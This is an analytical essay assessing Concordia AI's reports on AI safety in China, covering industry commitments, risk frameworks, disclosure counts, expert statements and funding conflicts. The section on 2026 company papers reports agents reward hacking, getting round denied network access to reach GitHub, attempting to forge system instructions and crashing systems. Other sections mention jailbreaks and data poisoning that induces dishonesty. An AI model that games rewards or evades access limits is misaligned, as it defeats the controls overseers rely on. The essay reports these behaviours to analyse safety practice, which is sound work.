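In December 2023, Ni Xingjun, a senior vice-president of the financial technology company Ant Group, said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse report the figure and warn in the slide's heading that it is difficult to verify. They conclude only that Chinese companies may have an incentive to improve their safety practices.

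They also offer partial support. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation set up under the UN framework, published a standard for testing the security of large language models. All the listed lead authors worked for Ant Group.

The standard is good evidence that Ant employed people who understood attacks on language models, since it is mainly about defending against them. It is poor evidence for the 20% figure, because a dozen specialists could write a standard whatever their share of the team. The figure also depends on what Ant counts as ethics work, which could include removing forbidden material from training data. Checking it would require a headcount and a description of what those people do.

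Concordia AI is less careful with the number elsewhere in the deck. It lists the number beside proposals that companies devote 10% to 20% of their staff or money to AI safety, with only the word "claims" as a warning. A reader could easily conclude that Ant had already met the target, although Ni was talking about ethics.

### Industry projects and commitments

Companies also act through industry associations, which publish more than their members do. The 2024 edition found that the industry alliance AIIA was the most active on frontier safety. Its safety committee was working on a risk management framework and a standard for coding models, and was exploring an alignment project. In January 2024, another AIIA group held a meeting on AGI risks.

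The committee had already published a safety benchmark, mostly about content and data security. Two of its tests, for AI "consciousness", checked whether a model appeals for rights and whether it shows hostility to humanity. These tests measure how a model talks about itself, so a model could pass both and still help someone break into a hospital's network.

On 24 December 2024, AIIA moved on to promises, when 17 companies signed its AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI called them the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. The companies promised to:

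- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test their models, for example by red-teaming
- strengthen data security
- secure their software and hardware
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out their commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for tests. It gave the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

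The commitments resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In a 2025 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer points to similar language on red-teaming for severe threats and on disclosing what models can and cannot do. Concordia AI saw an important difference in the Seoul commitments' greater emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks. A company that has promised only to red-team its model could find that the model gives useful help with a pathogen and still release it without breaking the promise. Setting a threshold means saying beforehand which test result would stop the release.

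An AI Frontiers article treats DeepSeek's absence from the second round of commitments, in July 2025, as conspicuous. A reader objected that the new text was only AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had no reason to sign yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just described how they were carrying out the original promises. If the reader is right, the absence means little. Even then, no outside body is known to have checked the companies' descriptions.

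Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and AI Frontiers found that none had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. A frontier safety framework sets out the tests and precautions that a developer plans to use as its models become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with such a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. That December, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that reviewers had found no public framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses abroad.

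### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The fullest Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which published it together in July 2025, rather than from a company. Concordia AI is therefore partly describing its own work when it reports on this part of the field.

The two organisations then used it to assess Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research and development without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each kind has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it normally while continuing to monitor it. If the model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards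 and restrict deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

All the recent models in the assessment fell in the green or yellow zones. In a later round, the testers added 17 more complex scenarios for cyber offence. They also found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

AI Frontiers calls this work a significant step for China, where there had been little testing for risks such as deception, but says the field is much less mature there than in the United States and Britain. The framework supplies the thresholds that AIIA's commitments lack, including red lines at which a company should stop, but no developer has to adopt them.

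### What companies admitted in 2026

By 2026, technical papers from Chinese developers had become much more informative about one frontier risk, agent misbehaviour. Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed that year's papers and found that all the companies reported trouble with reward hacking. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek described agents that used the network access in their test environments to search for answers online, including on the code-hosting site GitHub.

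DeepSeek disclosed the most. It reported that its model had reached GitHub through other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. This was a change from two years earlier, when the company published no safety results for DeepSeek-V2.

No company reported that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment or caused a security incident at another organisation. Colville adds that no outside evaluator has found evidence of either. But the papers have gaps. MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but did not say whether its agents had tried to escape a test environment. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training but did not mention that the model tended to look for answers elsewhere.

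The government also limits what companies can publish. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said that all of them were already public. It later took the list down and said that future findings would appear in state databases. Under rules from 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Concordia AI's reports would probably miss a serious incident that a company had reported only to the authorities.

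Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, from February 2026, points to another source: the prospectuses that Z.ai and MiniMax published when they went public. Companies have to be more careful in a prospectus than in an ethics statement, because investors can hold them to it. However, they write the prospectus to warn of anything that might hurt the share price, and those risks differ from the risks to the public.

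Some safety measures are visible even when a company publishes no paper about them. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release gives a developer a chance to find problems before everyone has the model. It also delays the developer somewhat in a fast market, so it is better evidence of concern about safety than a pledge.

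### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

Individual papers can make developers look better than they are, because readers notice the companies that publish something. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted all the releases it could find, including those with no safety information. The count covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

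According to The Indian Express, 31 of the releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. For the other 13, a company had apparently published something that did not meet the definition.

The definition is fairly strict. According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, SemiAnalysis required a number or a substantive conclusion, for example about harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's result to the model's other sizes and versions.

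Counting each size as a separate release lowers the percentage. If a company releases a model in six sizes and publishes results for the largest, SemiAnalysis records one release with a result and five without. Companies also differ in how they name and split their versions, so SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank them. Including 116 research models affects the percentage much less. Even if all 31 results belonged to the 741 product models, excluding the research models would raise the share only to 4.2%.

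The count starts in 2021, when models were weaker and hardly anyone published safety results, so a figure for 2026 alone would better reflect current practice. It also covers only disclosures. SemiAnalysis did not assess whether companies had tested their models internally, according to Baptista's Reuters story, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. Companies may well have run such tests, since registering a generative AI service involves a safety assessment that the public does not see.

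Two findings hold up despite these problems. First, at least 22 of the 31 results came only after launch, and once a company releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Second, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, and the number of small models in the count cannot explain that.

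SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. Leading American developers publish safety reports for some of their major models, but they also release many smaller ones, so they might also score poorly if counted by the same rules. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), for which a panel of experts graded eight companies. Asia Financial reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest, and that the three Chinese companies all received grades in the D range.

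These grades are judgements rather than counts and cover governance and planning as well as tests. The panel praised Chinese rules on incident reporting and content labelling, which it thought gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability in some respects. It also noted that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risks. Still, the American lead on published frameworks and risk assessments is consistent with Concordia AI's findings since 2023.

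### Concordia AI's own tests

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to test models directly. Its staff can ask every model the same questions, including models whose developers have published nothing. In each area of risk, the platform measures how capable a model is of something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, and how safely it behaves, for instance by refusing to help. A Risk Index combines the two measurements.

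A simple index of this kind would multiply a model's capability score by its rate of unsafe behaviour. A hypothetical model that scores 60 out of 100 for capability and behaves unsafely in 10% of tests would have an index of 6. If its successor scored 75 and behaved unsafely in 30% of tests, the index would be 22.5, nearly four times as high, although capability rose by only a quarter. Concordia AI's actual formula may weight the parts differently, but any index that combines them needs careful interpretation, because a rise can come from greater capability, more frequent unsafe behaviour or both.

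In its first results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform's highest index to date had risen over the previous year in all four areas:

| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These are cumulative maximums, so they can never fall. They reflect only the riskiest model so far and would look the same if every other model had become safer. The results for each model family are more mixed. The index stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, the cyber offence index peaked early and then fell, so some Chinese developers seem to have improved.

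In May, Concordia AI published results for the first quarter of 2026 showing that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese policy shows nearly the reverse pattern, as controls on agents have advanced further than anything on biological or chemical misuse. One possible reason is that developers already know how to train a model to refuse requests, and content rules give them plenty of practice. The new policies restrict what an agent can reach but would not make the model itself more honest, so tests of the model would not reflect them.

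In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise was much steeper than in 2025, but it coincided with version 2.0 of the platform, and new tests or a new formula can change an index even when the models stay the same. The increase is alarming if Concordia AI recalculated the older models' scores using the new method, but hard to interpret if it did not.

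### Checking what companies say

Tests can also show whether a company's account of its own model is accurate. China Media Project points out that the jailbreak success rate in DeepSeek's technical papers is up to three times as high as for comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said it had solved the problem with a "risk control system". But China Media Project's researchers jailbroke DeepSeek-R1 on the company's website, where that system was presumably running. Someone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the system.

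Moonshot similarly had not mentioned that its model Kimi K3 tended to search for answers outside a test environment. In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security tested the model in an environment that mistakenly allowed access to certain websites, and Colville reports that it went straight to GitHub.

Chinese institutions test models too. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found in late 2025 that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. AIIA's members had promised a year earlier to test for such problems. Concordia AI also reported that CAICT widened its safety benchmark in February 2026 to include frontier risks. Companies register for CAICT's assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, so those that expect poor results can choose not to take part.

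Concordia AI can test a model that anyone can download without the company's permission, and many of the leading Chinese models are downloadable. But it has to wait for the release, and a company may use its most capable model internally for months first. During that time, only the developer and those it gives access to can test the model.

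## Statements by experts and polls of the public

Chinese AI executives have sometimes described more serious AI risks in speeches than their companies have in technical papers. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in June 2024, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs because both could cause human extinction. Moonshot's chief executive mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Concordia AI collects remarks like these, along with open letters, conference talks, articles and joint declarations from international dialogues.

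For its review of 2024, Concordia AI drew on major Chinese conferences, international dialogues, state media and the publications of the think tank CAICT. It chose these sources for their prominence and their influence on government policy. It covered mainly experts who had voiced concern about frontier risks, while acknowledging that others held other views. The review is therefore a useful list of notable people who are worried, but not a representative sample of Chinese experts.

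### From rare warnings to a common topic

The 2023 edition traces warnings by leading Chinese experts back to 2016 but treats the early ones as exceptions. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, more academics began to discuss frontier risks, though still too few for China's two main AI conferences to hold dedicated discussions. By 2023 such discussion was common. Several Chinese experts signed that year's two best-known open letters. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the Center for AI Safety's letter ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

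Some experts also applied "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) to AI. The 2023 edition compares this Chinese idea to the precautionary principle in European policy. Officials already knew the phrase, so experts could use it to argue for caution without seeming to adopt a foreign concern.

To measure the change after 2023, Concordia AI counted the forums on AI safety or governance at three conferences backed by central ministries.

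| Conference | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World AI Conference | 10 of 133 forums | 15 of 107 forums |
| World Internet Conference summit | 0 of 1 AI forum | 2 of 4 AI forums |
| Zhongguancun Forum | 0 of 6 AI forums | 0 of 7 AI forums |

The share at the World AI Conference nearly doubled, from 7.5% to 14%. However, "governance" covers far more than frontier risk, and one of the forums in 2024 was Concordia AI's own. The numbers for the other two conferences are too small to show a trend. The table shows what organisers put on the programme, which can differ a good deal from what people talked about. For example, the 2023 Zhongguancun Forum counts as zero, even though the 2023 edition of the report singled it out for its in-depth discussion of frontier risks, which presumably took place in sessions on other subjects.

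### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts. Its conveners include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024, both led to declarations about misinformation, terrorists' use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and a loss of control over AI that could cause human extinction.

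At the second meeting, in Beijing, the participants agreed on five red lines that AI systems should not cross:

- autonomous replication or improvement, in which a system copies or improves itself without people's approval
- power seeking, in which a system acts to increase its own influence
- assisting weapon development, especially of weapons of mass destruction
- cyberattacks that a system carries out by itself and that do serious damage
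- deception, in which a system misleads its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

They also recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* lists Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance, among the key signatories. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed, as did ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, though in a personal capacity.

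Chinese officials were already familiar with these ideas. Premier Li Qiang had talked about red lines for AI at Davos in January, and TC260's February list of long-term risks covers most of what the scientists agreed on in March. The Chinese signatories were therefore probably taking little political risk. The overlap may exist because such experts had influenced TC260, or because both groups had read the same international research.

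The red lines identify outcomes to avoid but include no test that developers could use to recognise them. Participants partly addressed this in Venice in September 2024 by calling for developers to adopt frontier safety frameworks and for countries to coordinate their domestic oversight. In July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists signed what Concordia AI reported as the "Shanghai Consensus", which again addressed red lines.

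### How much to spend on safety

The first two dialogues both called on governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funds on safety and governance. The paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, co-written by some of the same scientists, called for the same minimum. Three prominent figures in Chinese AI named lower numbers, between 10% and 20%: Zhang Ya-Qin, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, the idea of any minimum had been almost absent from Chinese discussion until then.

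Zhang Ya-Qin is in both groups. He convened dialogues whose participants asked for a third of funds, but his own figure was at most 20%. The two positions may be compatible, because the lower figures refer to staff or funds. A hypothetical company with 1,000 developers might spend 1 billion yuan a year on research and development, including 700 million on computing power. A tenth of the staff would be 100 people, whose share of the remaining 300 million would be about 30 million yuan. A third of the whole budget would be 333 million, or 11 times as much.

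These percentages mean little without a definition of safety work. A company could count the staff who filter forbidden content, and Ant Group's claim about its ethics staff has the same problem. Still, the proposals show that some influential people were willing to ask companies to give something up for safety, which goes further than warning about extinction.

### Biological risk and official audiences

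Chinese experts began writing about AI and biology in late 2023. That October, Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosafety research centre at Tianjin University, said China needed to train people to manage the combined risks of AI and synthetic biology. In January 2024, a researcher at the State Council's think tank wrote about biosecurity risks from language models and from AI tools for biological design. CAICT mentioned the subject only by citing a UN report. Zhou, Ng and Tse call the discussion nascent and note that everyone who took part was an influential policy adviser. Their influence makes the three documents worth attention, but the documents are not evidence of widespread concern.

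Other experts raised concerns about AGI with Party and political advisory audiences. Gao Wen wrote two articles in November and December 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department. He warned that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, gave a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body. He raised the risk of losing control and proposed giving machines a "heart", meaning a value system that matches human values and norms.

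Gao's articles are stronger evidence than a conference talk, because editors at two Party newspapers were willing to print the word "extinction". Zhu's speech is more ambiguous. He warned about AGI, but he also made a case for building it by talking about how to achieve it and about China's competitive advantages.

State media covered similar themes in 2024. In July, the news agency Xinhua published an article on AI agents that deceive people, bypass safety measures and escape human control. In November, the *People's Daily* devoted a page to three expert essays on AI oversight, one of which was about agents that manipulate users' emotions or interact in unpredictable ways.

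### Expert statements since 2025

In April 2025, during the period the 2025 edition covers, the Politburo chose Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University to lecture at its study session on AI. Zheng specialises in computer vision and had rarely discussed large models in public. Concordia AI inferred from the choice that the leadership was interested in more than frontier models. It also noted that the session's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response was among the most specific language on AI safety in a high-level document so far.

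Three months later, at the World AI Conference, Zheng warned about loss of control of AI, as Concordia AI reported. His public talk is not evidence of what he told the Politburo in private. At the same conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

That conference and a warning about loss of control from an expert at a national security think tank both fall within the period of the 2026 edition. *AI Safety in China #23* covered the warning in late 2025. By then, security specialists as well as computer scientists were voicing concern. In July 2026, after the 2026 edition came out, speakers at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai, including Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, discussed recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build better AI systems).

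### What ten signatures can show

Zhou, Ng and Tse call the Chinese participants in the International Dialogues a "small but influential" group. Calling them influential is reasonable, given the positions they hold. Because the group is small, its views may not represent those of Chinese experts in general.

Suppose that China has 100 senior AI experts and ten of them sign a declaration about extinction. Only those ten may be worried, or 80 may be worried but the organisers invited only ten, or the others did not want to sign anything with foreigners. The declaration would have the same ten names in each case. To find out how many experts are worried, a researcher would have to pick, say, 50 of the 100 at random and ask them all the same question, preferably in confidence.

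More declarations would not be evidence of wider support among experts if the same people signed them. Yao and Fu Ying took part in the dialogues and, as the Carnegie Endowment found, also helped to build CnAISDA. Xue Lan signed the Beijing statement and spoke at the Shanghai forum two years later. Counting each appearance as a separate expert would overstate how many experts are involved.

Foreign collections of quotations have the same weakness. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gathers Chinese statements about risks such as the replacement and extinction of humankind. MIRI is an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and the title shows which kind of statement MIRI was looking for. A quotation that appears in both this collection and Concordia AI's work is not evidence that more experts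 agree.

Selected statements are better evidence that a view exists and that people can express it publicly than of what the average expert thinks. The Party newspapers' decision to print Gao's warnings shows that such views could be published in late 2023. A committee document such as TC260's framework has the advantage that nobody chose its contributors because they were worried, although they had to produce something their superiors would accept. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 of the framework as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks.

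### Two readings from autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow frontier development so that safeguards could keep up. The Chinese government rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper *China Daily* called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". The reaction revived an old argument about how much China cares about AI risk. According to ChinaTalk, some people say that China is intrinsically less concerned, while others announce once or twice a year, usually after a leader's speech, that China has started to take AI safety seriously.

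Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, is closer to the first group, though he thinks China has serious worries of its own. He argues that Chinese policymakers care more about political and social dangers, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that contradict the official position on Taiwan, children who become dependent on an AI companion, or a mass movement that could threaten the Party. They worry less about runaway progress because Chinese companies, which have less computing power, believe self-improving AI is still a long way off. If so, they have little reason to slow down and good reason to try to catch up.

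Chan acknowledges some signs of change. Chinese officials warned about security flaws in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and took notice when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities. State media widely covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July. A senior official of the internet regulator has since warned of "extreme loss of control".

Chan and Concordia AI largely agree about political leaders. Zhou, Ng and Tse also found little focus on frontier safety among top leaders in 2024. Concordia AI reported that CAICT ranked loss of control from AGI fairly low, and CAICT's reasoning was almost exactly what Chan describes. The state security minister's list of six AI risks also fits Chan's account. According to Vesti.bg, the six are threats to regime security, attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying, export restrictions, challenges to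 social control and the use of AI in war. But a minister in charge of counter-intelligence would probably think first of hostile states.

Chan overstates his case when he writes that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not warn about a threat to humanity. Baichuan's chief executive did so in 2024, and Zhipu's chief executive signed a declaration that mentioned the risk of extinction. Chan's claim that such warnings are not part of Chinese tech culture is better supported, since two executives are too few to represent a culture. His account of the technology is also somewhat inconsistent. He describes Chinese models as nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, so Chinese companies may not be able to regard self-improvement as distant for much longer.

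Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, says on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks the hostile response to Amodei gives the wrong impression, because Beijing is already planning a great deal of AI regulation. She also says that releasing open-weight models has become a geopolitical position for China. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, now build on Chinese ones.

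Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open releases. Based on China's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects the government would then restrict access rather than share what had happened. This would be a safety measure of a sort, but a bad one for other countries that had already downloaded the models.

The two accounts differ on what might make China slow down. If Chan is right, interest in slowing down should grow as Chinese companies get closer to self-improving AI. Schaefer's explanation is more political, so technical progress alone would not remove the objection. The evidence in Concordia AI's reports fits her first claim fairly well, since it includes a growing body of policy on agents and loss of control, but it bears less directly on her second. The Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing red lines accepted limits that would apply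 to Chinese systems too, including one on autonomous improvement. They seem to have been more willing than their government to see danger in China's progress. The reports cannot show how many of their colleagues would agree.

### Polls of the public

The claim that Chinese people are techno-optimists, which ChinaTalk also reports hearing, is about the public rather than experts. Concordia AI has had very little good evidence on it. In 2023 it found that the existing surveys were out of date, had few participants and often used imprecise questions. The surveys were weak evidence that people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms.

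In one survey of the public and AI scholars, respondents tended to think that AGI posed an existential risk but that people should develop it anyway. The 2023 edition says this suggests they considered the risk controllable. They might instead have thought that the benefits justified the risk, that AGI was too far off to worry about, or that another country would build it if China did not. The survey would have needed questions about these reasons to distinguish between them.

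The 2024 edition added one poll, conducted in early March 2024 by *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet. In it, 63% of respondents agreed that the continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. Zhou, Ng and Tse say that the poll clarified nothing because more than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear, and nobody asked respondents how they would weigh the dangers against the benefits.

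The age skew alone could change the result substantially. Suppose that two-thirds of the respondents, but only three in ten Chinese adults, were under 35. If 70% of the younger respondents and 49% of the older ones agreed, the poll would show 63% agreement, but the figure for all adults would be about 55%. If 56% of the younger respondents and 77% of the older ones agreed, the poll would still show 63%, but the figure for all adults would be about 71%. Reweighting by age would correct this, but not any other differences between the outlet's respondents and the rest of the population.

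Flaws in the wording are harder to correct afterwards. One respondent may have imagined a machine that refuses to shut down, another widespread fake videos, and a third the loss of jobs. All three could agree with the statement, but only the first would be worried about loss of control as Concordia AI uses the term. The word "might" also makes agreement easy, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can honestly agree.

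In their tentative summary, Zhou, Ng and Tse write that the public seems to think that AI does more good than harm, and that frontier AI could cause human extinction but is controllable. They advise caution because none of the polls was representative. A more useful survey would sample every age group and province, describe a specific event, such as an AI system resisting shutdown, and ask people how likely they think the event is and what they would give up to prevent it.

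## How far Concordia AI can be trusted as an interpreter

In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) relays the news from Politico in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*. Kwan Yee Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing AI development if the United States did too, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

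OpenAI's staff would have less reason to support slowing down if they wrongly believed that China never would. If they wrongly believed that China would slow down, they might make concessions that it did not return.

### Who uses the reports

Concordia AI has given such briefings since the first edition. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* lists policy institutes, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, among the bodies Concordia AI briefed. During the 2026 trip, its staff also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley.

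Journalists and analysts then reuse the material, which can make one source look like several. For example, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) supports its claim of rising concern with the 2023 edition, several quotations from Ng, and a full day of speeches on the risks of AGI at the 2023 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All three lead back to Concordia AI, which appears to have co-hosted that day of speeches.

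The article also includes other people's views. Jeffrey Ding said there had been substantial progress. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who works on interpretability, was less positive. He estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding.

Foreigners who don't read Chinese have few ways to check an account like this. Even those who travel to China may not be able to meet with companies there. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies refused to meet a group of US Congress advisers on a fact-finding trip, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Ding told Sixth Tone that people in the industry might worry about revealing their company's capabilities when they discuss safety.

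### Inside China but outside the state

Concordia AI is outside the Chinese government and the large laboratories, so it can publish its own judgements, but it is not present when leaders make decisions. In the 2024 edition, its evidence about the leadership consists of published speeches, work reports, essays and accounts of official visits. Foreign analysts have the same difficulty. One told China Media Project that "we have to infer" whether a prominent scientist's warnings reach the higher levels of government.

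Concordia AI is much more of an insider in the Chinese research and policy community. Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan spoke at its 2026 forum in Shanghai, and its staff can presumably ask such people what a document means. But Concordia AI needs them to keep coming, and some criticism could drive them away.

The third influence on its work is its foreign audience. Concordia AI took its scope from a British summit and its research categories from an American, and its readers want to know whether China shares their worries. A Chinese official might organise the subject differently. Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the state security minister's essay on AI risks did not mention human extinction. A report that followed the minister's priorities would give little space to most of what Concordia AI covers.

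These circumstances are reasons to check the reports, but not evidence of bias. An institute in Washington also has funders, official contacts and opinions about China. Readers have to judge from what Concordia AI publishes whether its position has distorted its work.

### Consulting fees and scarce money

Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose a potential conflict of interest on slide 104 of 107 in the 2024 edition. They write that Concordia AI is independent and that no government or political group funds it, but that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They add that none of this business was related to the report.

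This is more than many publishers disclose, but it leaves out the companies' names, the amounts, the share of Concordia AI's income they make up, and its other sources of income. An organisation that earned 5% of its budget from ten small clients could make the same statement as one that earned 60% from Tencent.

They also don't describe what the clients paid for. Chinese companies often need help with safety because they can't launch a public AI product until it is on a government list. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 approved companies and describes vendors who offer to handle the filing. Nothing suggests that Concordia AI sells this service, but a reader would judge advice on filing differently from, say, advice on testing models for biological risk.

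A Chinese organisation of this kind would find it difficult to refuse company money. ChinaTalk's October 2026 analysis of Chinese AI safety funding reports that Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education. The analysis estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money".

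Foreign donations would be hard to substitute for income from companies. Many Chinese nonprofits had received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but in the years after the law on overseas nonprofits took effect, they came to receive about the same share from Chinese sources. An independent group that wants to study AI companies may therefore have to get part of its income from companies, and state money would compromise its independence more directly.

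The chapter on companies, where any influence from the fees would most likely show, is among the least flattering in the 2024 edition. In it, Zhou, Ng and Tse criticise Zhipu AI and DeepSeek by name and cast doubt on Ant Group's figure for its ethics staff. This is good evidence that Concordia AI wasn't trying to please the industry as a whole, but it can't rule out gentler treatment of particular clients, because outsiders don't know who they are.

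### Reporting on its own work

A harder problem is that Concordia AI helps create some of the activity it reports. In the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse rate the Safety and Security Governance Committee of AIIA, the industry alliance, as the most active on frontier safety. Twenty-eight slides later, they list among Concordia AI's achievements its selection as deputy chief expert of AIIA's "AI Safety Governance Committee". This is apparently the same committee under a slightly different English name, so a reader could easily miss the connection.

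Concordia AI does not mention the post on its conflicts of interest slide either, though it says there in general terms that it advises on policy and takes part in AI safety work in China. A reader who has just seen a statement of independence would want to know about an expert post in a government-supervised association, even though the post does not make Concordia AI part of the government.

The authors were sometimes critical of the committee, as their comments on its benchmark show. Their involvement may be how they knew that the committee was "exploring" a project on alignment, since outsiders rarely hear about such early plans. The rating could well be right, but it is a comparative judgement by an organisation with a role in the body it rated highest, and it belonged on the same slide as the disclosure.

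Readers can sometimes check whether a finding holds without Concordia AI's contribution. For example, one of the safety and governance forums that Concordia AI counted at the 2024 World AI Conference was its own. Excluding it lowers the share of such forums only from 14% to about 13%, so the rise since 2023 does not depend on Concordia AI's own activity.

Concordia AI's reliability as an interpreter becomes harder to judge as it takes on more work. It has since written a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the laboratories it criticised in 2024. If a later edition counts the framework as a sign of progress in China, a reader can't correct for Concordia AI's involvement just by subtracting one from a total. A fair test would compare how Concordia AI judges Shanghai AI Lab's own model releases before and after the partnership.

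The newsletter also mixes reporting with promotion. On 17 July 2026, Concordia AI published a post about Xi Jinping's first appearance at the World AI Conference that also invited readers to its forum there. The invitation is open and harmless, but Xi's presence made the conference more important, which gave Concordia AI a reason to emphasize it when seeking attendees for its forum.

### The case for cooperation

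Concordia AI openly wants China and the West to cooperate. In the 2024 edition, the chapter on international governance has a slide of Concordia AI's own ideas, clearly labeled as proposals. They include joint progress on safety standards and tests, more international funding for technical research, and support for underrepresented languages in new models.

Its chief executive, Tse, has argued the case more forcefully in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an article for *Time*. He attacks an argument he finds common in American policy and technology circles, that because China doesn't care about AI safety, the United States would be foolish to hold back. He thinks this argument provides an excuse for a reckless race. To refute it, he needs to show only that China cares to some extent, but the headline is a much stronger claim.

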